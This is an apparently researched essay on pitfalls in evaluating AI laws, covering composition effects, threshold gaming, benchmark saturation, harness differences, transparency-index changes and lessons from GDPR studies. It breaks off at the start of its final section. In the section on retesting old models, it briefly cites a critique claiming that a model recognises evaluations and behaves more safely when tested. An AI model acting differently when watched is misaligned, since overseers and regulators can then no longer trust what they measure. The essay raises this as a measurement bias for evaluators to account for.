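When new models cross a line, they can change the average for regulated models even if no individual model changes. This is a composition effect. Suppose an evaluator gives two regulated models safety scores of 80 and 70 out of 100. A year later, their developers have improved the safeguards and the scores are 82 and 72, but two new models have crossed the threshold with scores of 50 and 52:

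```
before:  (80 + 70) / 2            = 75
after:   (82 + 72 + 50 + 52) / 4  = 64

improvement in the original models:  77 − 75         =  +2
effect of the entrants:              1/2 × (51 − 77) = −13
change in the average:               2 − 13          = −11
```

The average fell by 11 points although every original model improved. An evaluator who looked only at the average might conclude that the law had made models less safe.

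In this example, entrants make up half of the final group, which is plausible. If the number of models above 10^25 rises from 45 to 77 during 2026, as forecast, 42% of the models at the end of the year will be new. The share among models still in service could be higher, because developers retire older models.

Raising the threshold can produce the opposite illusion. If the Commission raised it and both entrants fell below the new threshold, the average would jump from 64 to 77 on the day of the change. In California, the average can also shift when companies enter the upper tier. A developer with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would join that tier in 2028 and could lower the tier's average, even if the developer's practices were improving.

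The law could have raised the entrants' scores despite the −13. If they would have scored 40 and 42 without the law, it raised each score by ten points. Splitting the change into two parts removes the arithmetical illusion, but the evaluator still needs to estimate what each part would have been without the law.

### Which models to follow

An evaluator could follow all models above the line, a fixed cohort, each year's entrants or the few most capable models. The table assumes that the two original models were the first year's entrants and are still the most capable a year later:

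| Population | Average score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All models above the line | 75 to 64 | How safe is the average regulated model now? |
| A fixed cohort | 75 to 77 | Have the models that were regulated at the start become safer? |
| Each year's entrants | 75 to 51 | Are newly regulated models safer than last year's? |
| The top two by capability | 75 to 77 | How safe are the most capable models? |

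The results range from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 2 points. The evaluator should therefore choose the population before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a supporter or opponent of the law could choose the population that gives the result they want.

The average for all regulated models helps a regulator plan how many inspectors it needs, but it gives an obscure model as much weight as one with millions of users. If the two original models account for 95% of use after the entrants arrive, the average weighted by use is 0.95 × 77 + 0.05 × 51 = 75.7. The typical user's model has become slightly safer since the first year, even though the unweighted average has fallen by 11 points.

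With a fixed cohort, new models can't change the average, but departures still can. If a developer retires the model with a score of 72, the cohort's average rises from 75 to 82, but only two of those seven points come from improvement. The other five come from the departure. The evaluator can correct for this by comparing the surviving model's score with its earlier one. But a cohort of model versions will soon have few survivors, and it can't show whether developers train their later models more safely.

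Following each year's entrants captures changes in training, so it suits rules that act mainly before release. But as compute gets cheaper, different kinds of developers cross the threshold. The first entrants may come from companies with large safety teams, and later ones from companies with hardly any safety staff. An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting new entrants from already covered developers separately from those of newly covered developers.

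For laws meant to prevent catastrophes, the most capable models are probably the best main population to study, since they can do the most damage and amending the threshold doesn't change which models are in the group. The evaluator would need to choose them by capability rather than compute, because choosing by compute would exclude models like o1-mini. But there are few such models, and after a year of releases the top two would almost certainly be new, so the effect of a new generation would still be mixed with the effect of the law.

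### Comparing models on either side of a line

Researchers could also use a threshold to form a comparison group. In a regression discontinuity design, they compare cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it, such as students who narrowly won or missed a scholarship. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a sudden difference at the cut-off is probably due to the treatment. This design could help evaluate AI laws because both groups can come from the same months, so a new generation of models would affect both.

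This works only if developers can't choose their side, and they can. A developer decides how much compute to use before and during training, and the threshold is public. Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 or arrange their operations to avoid the revenue limit. Suppose the law has no effect, careful developers' models answer 8% of harmful requests and careless developers' models answer 16%. If careless developers tend to stay below the line, so that careful ones make up three quarters of the models above it but only one quarter of those below:

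```
above the line:  0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10%
below the line:  0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 16 = 14%
apparent effect: 10 − 14 = −4 percentage points
```

The evaluator would credit the law with four points that came entirely from developers' choices. One warning sign would be an unusually large number of models just below the compute threshold and very few just above it. But an even spread wouldn't prove that the groups were alike, because careful developers might cross the threshold in one direction while an equal number of careless ones crossed in the other.

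The evaluator also has to know how much compute each model used, which many developers don't disclose. When Epoch AI lacks the details, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One version of Qwen-2.5 had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The method is also circular if the evaluator is studying capability, because it groups models by compute estimates that are themselves based on capability.

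There may be too few models close to the threshold to study. Six models on Epoch's list have estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and two of those are versions of Inflection-2. All six came out before the EU's duties began, so they can serve only as a baseline.

Even the exceptions in the EU's rule complicate the comparison, because some models above the line escape the duties and some below it don't. Researchers can adjust for this if they know how often it happens. Say 90% of models just above the line are regulated and 20% of those just below, and the share of harmful requests that models answer drops by 3.5 percentage points at the line:

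```
effect of regulation = −3.5 / (0.9 − 0.2) = −5 points
```

The adjustment doesn't help if developers chose which side of the threshold their models would fall on. It also estimates the effect only for models near the threshold whose legal status depends on crossing it. Grok-3's training compute was 46 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so we could infer little about it from a result for models near that threshold.

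The revenue limit in SB 53 may be harder to manipulate, since companies rarely want to earn less and the law counts their affiliates' revenue. Evaluators could estimate the effect of the upper tier's extra duties by comparing developers with revenue of $450 million and $550 million. But the developers in both groups would need to have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and there may be only one or two such companies on each side of the limit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests using a company's total spending on AI research or compute as the trigger, but this would leave the same shortage of companies near the threshold.

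A change in the threshold might give evaluators a better opportunity. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose the presumption of systemic risk, while larger ones would keep it. Developers could no longer choose which side of the new threshold their already trained models fell on. An evaluator could check whether developers that left the stricter tier reduced testing more than those that stayed. However, companies have been asking for this change since 2025, so the evaluator would need testing records from before they had reason to expect it.

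## Measures that change or reach their ceiling

An evaluator who follows the right models can still get a misleading result if the measurement changes between the two periods, a threat that Campbell and Stanley called instrumentation. In AI it has four main causes. The best models may score so close to a test's maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them, which is called saturation. The test's developers may rewrite its questions. Testers may use different software to run the same questions. People may start to report a larger or smaller share of incidents.

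For tests, the direction of the error depends on whether a high score is bad news, as on a hacking test, or good news, as on a test of refusing harmful requests:

| Change | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Hides growing danger, so the law looks better than it is | Hides improvement, so the law looks worse |
| Harder questions | Scores fall, so the law looks better | Scores fall, so the law looks worse |
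| Stronger testing procedure | Models succeed more often, so the law looks worse | More attacks get through, so the law looks worse |

Easier questions and weaker procedures have the opposite effects. Fuller reporting of incidents raises the count and makes the law look worse, while waning interest in reporting makes it look better.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests, announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The test puts a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, as Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026*. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

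The Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models began between March and November. An evaluator who had chosen this test would have found almost no difference between frontier models in March, because all of them scored near zero. With the adapted setup, the test could not have measured any further progress after November.

A formula from item response theory shows how a ceiling distorts the result. Educational testers developed the theory to compare students who took different exams, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI models:

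```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C = the model's capability
D = the test's difficulty, on the same scale
α = the slope, or how sharply the test separates models near its difficulty
```

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. For ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same family, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should raise its score from 25% to 72%. If it then improves from 160 to 170, its score should rise from about 96% to 99%. Capability increases by 10 in both cases, but the score rises by 47 percentage points in the first and about four in the second.

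A comparison group doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the regulated developers' models go from 96% to 99% on a hacking test with that slope, while unregulated developers' models go from 60% to 85%. Difference-in-differences gives 3 − 25 = −22 points, which would suggest that the law greatly slowed the growth of a dangerous ability. But on the capability scale, the regulated models gained slightly more than the unregulated ones, 6.7 points compared with 6.3.

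### How fast tests saturate

Epoch AI estimates that tests tend to saturate within one to three years. In the largest recent study, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based tests and found high or very high saturation in 29. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on each test with the difference that chance could produce:

```
R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference
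saturation index = e^(−R²)
```

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. On a test with 400 questions, top scores of 80% and 60% give an index of 0.14, and scores of 95% and 92% give 0.86.

These results depend on how heavily the calculation weights a test's length. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. A test with 400 questions counted as having 20. If all 400 counted, the index for scores of 95% and 92% would be 0.05 instead of 0.86. When they counted every question, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of the index's five bands, though the ranking of the tests changed little. We can therefore be fairly confident about which tests are more saturated than others, but not that nearly half are saturated.

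The index also doesn't distinguish a ceiling from a shared failure. If the top five models all score around 1%, the index is close to 1, even though the models have plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and point out that a new kind of model can make such a test useful again. This is roughly what happened with ARC-AGI-3. A real ceiling can also be well below 100%, because mistakes in a test's answer key keep models from earning full marks.

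About 43% of the tests released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant, and a snapshot of tests of different ages can't show how long each took to saturate. Longer tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private.

Tests written by experts were less often saturated than other tests of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as an unsaturated example. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on its second version, ARC-AGI-2, in December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later, Faisal reports, four teams in a public competition had passed 85%, which left much less room for scores to rise.

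### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much the testing procedure can matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

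| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

An evaluator who used the standard harness in September and the adapter in November would report a rise of 37.3 points. The adapter alone raises the September model's score by 37.2 points. If the evaluator used the adapter first and the standard harness second, the score would fall by 29.6 points even though the newer model is better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September runs cost less with the adapter ($19,000) than with the standard harness ($26,000).

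The standard harness treats every developer's model alike, so it is better for comparing companies or dates. But a criminal would use the best software available, so a test of dangerous abilities that uses only minimal software may underestimate the danger. An evaluator should probably use both the old standard harness, to measure change, and the strongest current one, to judge today's risk.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

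The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, with one point for each indicator, such as the size of the training data or a policy for protecting whistleblowers. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025, which the index's authors round to 40 in some places and 41 in others. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe changes in nearly everything behind those averages:

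| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who prepared the reports | Index team | Companies | Companies for 7, index team for 6 |

The index itself caused much of the rise in 2024. It began asking companies for reports, and they responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public did learn more, but a before-and-after evaluation could have credited the effect of these requests to a law that took effect that winter. Campbell and Stanley list this threat to validity under "testing".

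Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| Company | Change in score | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | +31 | Company |
| Writer | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | −5 | Index team |
| Google | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| OpenAI | −14 | Company |
| Meta | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | −37 | Index team |

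The average change for these nine is a fall of between five and six points. The rest of the 17-point fall comes from which companies the index scored. The four newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5 according to the scores that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives. The five companies that left had scored above average:

```
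all 14 companies, 2024:          58
nine returning companies, 2024:  about 55   (departures: about −3)
the same nine, 2025:             49         (same companies: −5 to −6)
all 13 companies, 2025:          41         (newcomers: −8.5)
```

Even the five or six points partly reflect a change in who prepared the reports, not just a change in openness. In 2025, reports prepared by companies averaged 54 and those prepared by the index team averaged 25, partly because a company can disclose things that outsiders can't find. Anthropic and Mistral switched from one kind of report to the other. Among the seven companies that prepared their own reports both times, the average score fell by only one or two points, although five of the seven scored lower.

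The new indicators make the comparison harder still. Wan and colleagues made several of them stricter, for instance by no longer giving a point for vague statements, such as saying that a model can generate text. They made others easier by asking for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. We can't tell from the totals which kind of change had more effect.

Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral lost a point because its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, so part of its fall comes from model turnover. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the results as a general decline, but notes that the criteria changed. That description fits Meta and OpenAI, but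 about two thirds of the fall in the average came from the change in which companies were assessed, and the typical returning company may have become only slightly less transparent.

The 2025 edition also compares companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that didn't. Signatories averaged 45.0, 11.2 points above the 33.8 average for the others. The signatories include xAI, which signed only one chapter. Wan and colleagues don't attribute this difference to the Code, since it appeared midway through their work and the EU couldn't yet impose penalties. Without IBM's score of 95, the signatories' average would also fall to 37.9, reducing the gap to about four points.

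Later editions may be more useful for evaluating the Act. The index team matched its 2025 indicators on training data to the summary that the EU requires companies to publish, so companies' scores should rise if they comply. An evaluator would have to use 2025 as the baseline, because the 2024 indicators were different.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Exam boards also have to compare results from different tests, since they can't give every year's students the same exam. They can repeat some questions from an earlier exam. If the new students do better on the repeated questions, they are probably more able, even if harder questions elsewhere in the exam lower their total marks.

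The transparency index has nine shared indicators, too few for a reliable link. Changing one answer would move a company's score on those nine by 11 percentage points. Scores on the nine may also be poor predictors of scores on the other 91.

AI researchers can link two tests through models that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose model A took only the old test, before a law, and scored 73%. Model B took only a harder new test, after the law, and scored 50%. A third model, M, took both. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, rearranging the item-response formula converts each score into a distance between capability and difficulty:

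```
C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / 0.1

model A, old test, 73%:  C(A) = D(old) + 10
model B, new test, 50%:  C(B) = D(new)

model M, old test, 88%:  C(M) = D(old) + 20
model M, new test, 27%:  C(M) = D(new) − 10

so D(new) = D(old) + 30
and C(B) − C(A) = 30 − 10 = +20
```

The raw score fell by 23 percentage points, but capability rose by 20 points on the index's scale, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing those two models at 130 and 150.

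The comparison depends entirely on model M. If a lucky run had raised M's score on the new test to 35%, the estimated gain would drop from 20 points to 16. Errors matter much more near the ceiling, where the difference between 98% and 99% on the old test would move M by seven points on the capability scale. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. When many models take both tests, their individual errors tend to cancel out.

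In practice, the overlap is small. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, even after removing every model with three or fewer scores. They think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them. An evaluator who relied on such a test could also overestimate the newest models' capability.

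The choice of linking models also matters, because a single number can't describe everything a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on software tests than their general score predicts, and worse on maths tests. If the old test was in maths, the new one was in software, and only Claude models had taken both, the new test would look easier than it was. The evaluator would then underestimate how much later models had improved.

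The "before" figure can also change after the evaluator has recorded it. Epoch AI fits all the models and tests together, so a new result can slightly shift the score of an old model whose own data haven't changed (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). An evaluator can keep a dated copy of the data, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, did in April 2026. The audit also repeated its analysis with an index from Artificial Analysis, and two of its main results kept the same direction, though that index covered only 55% of the papers. Artificial Analysis rescales its index whenever it revises the underlying tests, so Zhang and colleagues fitted their own item-response model to the separate test scores for their study of model turnover.

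A linked scale can't remove the uncertainty about trends either. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected the doubling within two or three months. But in simulations with no speed-up, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A change in the index's trend soon after a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence by itself. The Epoch index also measures general capability, so an evaluator of safety rules would need to build a similar scale from safety tests that have enough models in common.

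### Retesting old models

The most direct solution is to give the new test to the old models. This replaces a statistical link with a measurement, and it works whether the questions or the procedure changed. We know how much the adapter matters for GPT-6 Astra only because ARC Prize ran the same model with and without it.

Retesting a model requires access to it, and half of all model versions leave service within about 16 months. Besides the saved weights, the evaluator needs the standing instructions, safety filters, tools and settings used with the model, and the method used to grade its answers. If the model is still on sale, the evaluator also has to know that it is the same version that was tested before. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no adequate protocol for naming and retiring versions.

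The old and new versions of a test are easiest to link when the test changes. If testers run both versions on every model then available, they get many linking models and don't need to recover any of them later. Epoch AI tests older models as well as recent ones, which helps to build this overlap.

A retest can still mislead if newer models recognise the test. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of an Anthropic safety report, argues that the company's model detects evaluations. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 12% when it doesn't. If an old model recognises the test in 10% of attempts and a new one in 60%, then:

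```
old model:  0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11%
new model:  0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 =  6%
```

The measured share falls by five points, although both models behave identically with ordinary users. A law that took effect between the two tests would appear to have nearly halved the problem. The bias can reverse if the old model was better at recognising the test.

Repeating the same questions may make this worse, because they can end up in the training data of later models. New questions reduce that risk but make the results harder to compare with the baseline. An evaluator could use both old and new questions, and compare the test results with a sample of real conversations if the developer provides one.

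### When more reports look like more harm

Incident counts avoid some of these problems because they concern what happens in the world. But a database contains only the incidents that somebody notices and reports:

```
recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported
```

Suppose 200 incidents occur in the year before a law and 150 in the year after. If people report 10% of them before the law and 40% after it, the yearly count in the database rises from 20 to 60, even though incidents fell by a quarter. Because the reporting rate quadrupled, incidents would have to fall by more than 75% for the count to fall at all.

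Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories and submissions from readers, so a law can raise the count simply by getting journalists interested. The count may later fall because chatbot mistakes are no longer news. More people also use AI each year, so an evaluator should divide incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of conversations, where companies disclose it.

Software security provides a recent parallel. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos, and reports signs that AI is finding them at scale. Many of those flaws were probably in the software already. Someone who used the number of disclosures to measure how insecure software was could conclude that security had suddenly got worse, when people were learning about flaws they could now fix.

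Serious incidents are harder to overlook, so an evaluator can check whether deaths and large losses rise along with minor complaints. If only the minor ones rise, better reporting is a likely explanation, as it may have been for Britain's small offshore leaks. An independent record can help to estimate how much goes unreported. In the example, suppose insurers know of 30 incidents each year. Three of them are also in the public database before the law, and 12 are after it:

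```
estimated total = database count × insurers' count / number in both

before: 20 × 30 / 3  = 200
after:  60 × 30 / 12 = 150
```

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the two records are independent, and it will underestimate the total if insurers and journalists tend to hear about the same cases. It is also unreliable when few incidents appear in both records. If four incidents had appeared in both records before the law instead of three, the first estimate would have been 150, and the apparent improvement would have disappeared.

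## What before-and-after studies of the GDPR show

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest large precedent for evaluating AI rules. It restricts how firms collect, store and share personal data, and it covers websites, apps and online services that change constantly and reach customers worldwide. Like the AI Act, it binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU and bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue.

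The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018, so companies had two years to prepare. Johnson (2024), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reviews studies of the law and describes three difficulties for researchers: the law affected companies far outside Europe, compliance and enforcement varied widely, and the law restricted some of the data researchers rely on.

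### Five studies of one date

Websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, measure visits and host videos. A visitor's browser connects to these vendors automatically, often sending them an identifier, so a researcher can count them without the site's help. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) used software that appeared to be in France to open the home pages of 27,303 popular sites up to 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%.

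Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, also counted connections to vendors, following more than 110,000 sites. Their data covered the whole year before the law applied, so they could use an interrupted time series. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied page views and sales at 1,084 online firms that measured their traffic with Adobe's software.

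*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) studied investments in young technology companies. Its data came from Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

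| Study | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | The same sites just before the law applied | May to December 2018 | 15% fewer vendors after a week |
| Peukert and colleagues | The sites' earlier trend | May 2017 to November 2018 | Fewer vendors, even at sites the law didn't cover |
| Goldberg and colleagues | The same sites a year earlier | Matching weeks of 2017 and 2018 | 12% fewer recorded page views, with a similar fall in revenue |
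| Janßen and colleagues | Earlier quarters | July 2016 to October 2019 | A third of apps disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by 47% |
| Jia and colleagues | The United States, then other countries | Up to a year after the law applied | 26% fewer European deals |

### Early and late reactions

A website can drop a vendor quickly, so it has little reason to do so months before a deadline. About three quarters of the fall in vendors happened between the scans of 23–24 May and 25–28 May. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the law took effect, so they couldn't see earlier changes, but Peukert and colleagues' data showed vendor use growing by 6% over the previous year. Widespread early cuts would probably have slowed or reversed that growth. If some sites did cut vendors early, the law's full effect was larger than 15%.

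Goldberg and colleagues checked for early and late reactions by leaving out the four weeks on either side of the deadline. The estimated fall in page views grew from 11.7% to 16.0%, which could mean some sites complied late. The researchers also repeated their analysis with eight false start dates, seven to 14 weeks before the real one. The false dates gave smaller estimates in the opposite direction, and only one was statistically significant.

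Janßen and colleagues expected the GDPR to affect new apps before existing ones. A developer deciding in 2017 whether to build an app had to consider its revenue after the law took effect in May 2018, so the law could discourage the project immediately. An existing app could keep earning money until the deadline. The data fit this explanation. About 200,000 new apps appeared each quarter until mid-2017, and that number then fell as the deadline approached. The number of apps removed jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018.

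An AI law could also affect some decisions earlier than others, so a baseline from the month before it applies might work for existing models but be too late for decisions about new ones.

Investors can also react early, because they care about a company's future profits. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used data from 2014 to 2019, starting two years before the EU adopted the law.

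### Effects outside Europe

The GDPR applies when either the website or the visitor is in the EU, so it does not cover visits by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU. Peukert and colleagues found that vendor connections fell even for those visits. But the spillover may have been small for most of these sites. According to Johnson, non-EU sites that mainly served people outside the EU cut very few vendors for American visitors.

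Goldberg and colleagues used the same sites' 2017 data as their main comparison because the law couldn't have spilled over into the previous year. But that comparison can't remove something that happened only in 2018, such as a change in the world economy. They therefore also compared European visitors with North American visitors to the same sites, and tried combining the two methods:

| Comparison | Recorded page views | Recorded revenue |
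|---|---|---|
| The same sites in 2017 | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| North American visitors in 2018 | −8.1% | −5.6% |
| Both together | −5.4% | −13.9% |
| A weighted mix of sites from 2017 | −8.7% | −1.4% |

The combined method subtracts the change among North Americans from the change among Europeans, with each measured against 2017. In log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small, the calculation for page views is:

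```
Europe:         −12.3
North America:   −6.7
difference:      −5.6 log points, or −5.4%
```

Goldberg and colleagues interpret the smaller page-view estimates as evidence that the GDPR also affected North American traffic. That's plausible, because a firm may use the same privacy settings everywhere. But an unrelated fall in web traffic on both continents would produce the same numbers. The revenue figures also give little support to the spillover explanation, since North American revenue showed no clear fall and subtracting it barely changed the estimate.

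An unaffected group was even harder to find in the app study. Among apps from EU developers, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the law applied. For apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A difference-in-differences estimate based on these figures could be close to zero or even suggest that the GDPR protected European apps. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, but the figures are equally consistent with a cause unrelated to the law.

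Investment can spill over in either direction. If American investors responded to the GDPR by moving money from Europe to the United States, American deals would increase. Subtracting that increase would make the fall in Europe look too large. If the law discouraged investment in both places, the estimate would be too small. (Johnson's review gives these directions the other way round, which doesn't fit the subtraction.)

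Jin and colleagues added a comparison between industries. They looked at whether industries that depend heavily on data lost more investment than other industries in Europe, and then whether the same gap appeared in the United States:

```
effect = (data-heavy industries − other industries, change in Europe)
         − (data-heavy industries − other industries, change in the US)
```

An economic slump across all European industries would cancel out in the first line, and a worldwide loss of interest in data companies would cancel out between the two lines. Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative decline in European funding rounds that involved American investors but no EU ones. An earlier version of the study reported a 21% fall, according to ITIF (2025), but that figure covered deals led by American investors, so the two aren't directly comparable. This design would overstate the loss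 if investors moved money from data-heavy European companies to similar American ones.

### Google's purge and Apple's browser

Janßen and colleagues treated the sudden disappearance of apps in spring 2018 as strong evidence that the GDPR caused it. Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response* that Google removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android. The company was also acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

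Daily counts make this explanation hard to dismiss. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, when it began to fall again, dropping by a further 750,000 by October. In these figures, about 45% of the decline came before 19 May. Janßen and colleagues collected data only once a quarter, so they couldn't separate the two falls.

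Their other evidence is also inconclusive. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates. Developers giving up on GDPR compliance could explain both patterns, but so could Google removing outdated and intrusive apps.

Apple's app store offers a partial check, since Google's clean-up didn't apply there. Kollnig and Binns note that the total number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant between the first two quarters of 2018, but Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by about half in both stores. The evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drove out a third of existing ones. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said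 they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

Browsers changed in the same period. In September 2017, Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which limits tracking in its Safari browser, according to Insights for Professionals' *How to Work with Data Privacy Restrictions and Still Get High Quality Data*. Johnson and colleagues made all their scans with Chrome, so Safari's restrictions couldn't directly change their counts. Almost all of Goldberg and colleagues' 2017 data came from before the Safari change, and all their 2018 data came after it. If the change had a constant effect throughout 2018, that effect would cancel out, because it was present both before and after May. If the effect grew during the year, some of the fall in page views could be due to Apple's change.

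A further change to Safari in March 2019 shortened the life of some cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. Ebiquity's *Shifting sands in data privacy* reports that this directly affected data collection by Adobe's software. Goldberg and colleagues' data ended before then, but a study using the same data source with a two-year window would have had to account for the change.

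The GDPR itself also changed what Adobe could record. If visitors refuse to let a site collect their data, their page views may disappear from the records even though the visits still happen:

```
recorded page views = actual page views × share recorded

no real loss:    1.000 × 0.883 = 0.883
real loss of 8%: 0.919 × 0.961 = 0.883
```

Both lines give the observed fall of 11.7%. Recorded page views and revenue per visit had risen, which suggests that visitors who allowed tracking were more active than those who refused. The researchers used this to separate lost records from lost business. SIEPR's *Balancing act*, a summary by Goldberg, puts the share of visitors who refused between 0.6% and 11.7%, and the real loss of revenue at 0.4% or more. The recorded fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much the GDPR hurt these businesses.

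### Effects that faded and effects that grew

How large the GDPR's effect appears also depends on when the researchers stopped measuring:

| Outcome | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% after one week | About 0 after 27 weeks |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% after one week | −6% after 27 weeks |
| Weekly visits to websites | −4.9% after 3 months | −10.0% after 18 months |
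| Data stored in Microsoft's cloud, EU relative to US | A modest fall at first | −26% in the second year |

The figures for weekly visits come from *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024), which estimated a separate effect for each of 6,387 websites. About 24% of them gained visits, so some visits moved from one site to another, which the average fall does not show. The cloud figures come from a study by Demirer and colleagues that Johnson summarises.

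The GDPR may still have been reducing vendor use after the number of vendors recovered. Vendor use had been growing by 6% a year, so without the law the average might have risen from 14.5 to about 15 by December. The actual average was about 14.6, which is around 0.4 vendors, or 3%, lower. This is a rough estimate because nobody knows whether the earlier growth would have continued. Peukert and colleagues also found a lasting fall in cookies from outside companies, even though overall connections to vendors soon resumed their upward trend.

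Weak enforcement is another likely reason for the recovery. European regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but issued no fines for its cookie practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. According to SIEPR, sites in countries with reputedly lenient regulators were more likely to bring vendors back, and did so sooner. Developers of AI models had a similar year without fines after their duties under EU law began in August 2025. An evaluator who measured their behaviour only in that year might miss both a later relaxation and a stronger reaction once the Commission could impose penalties.

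Johnson and colleagues checked the vendor result against two later events. The advertising industry changed its system for obtaining consent in autumn 2020, and the French regulator set websites a compliance deadline in April 2021. They found that vendor use fell and the market became more concentrated after both events, as in May 2018. This is better evidence than a single drop, because an unrelated cause would have had to appear at the right time on all three occasions.

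### What AI evaluators don't have

The GDPR studies had several advantages that are mostly missing for frontier AI:

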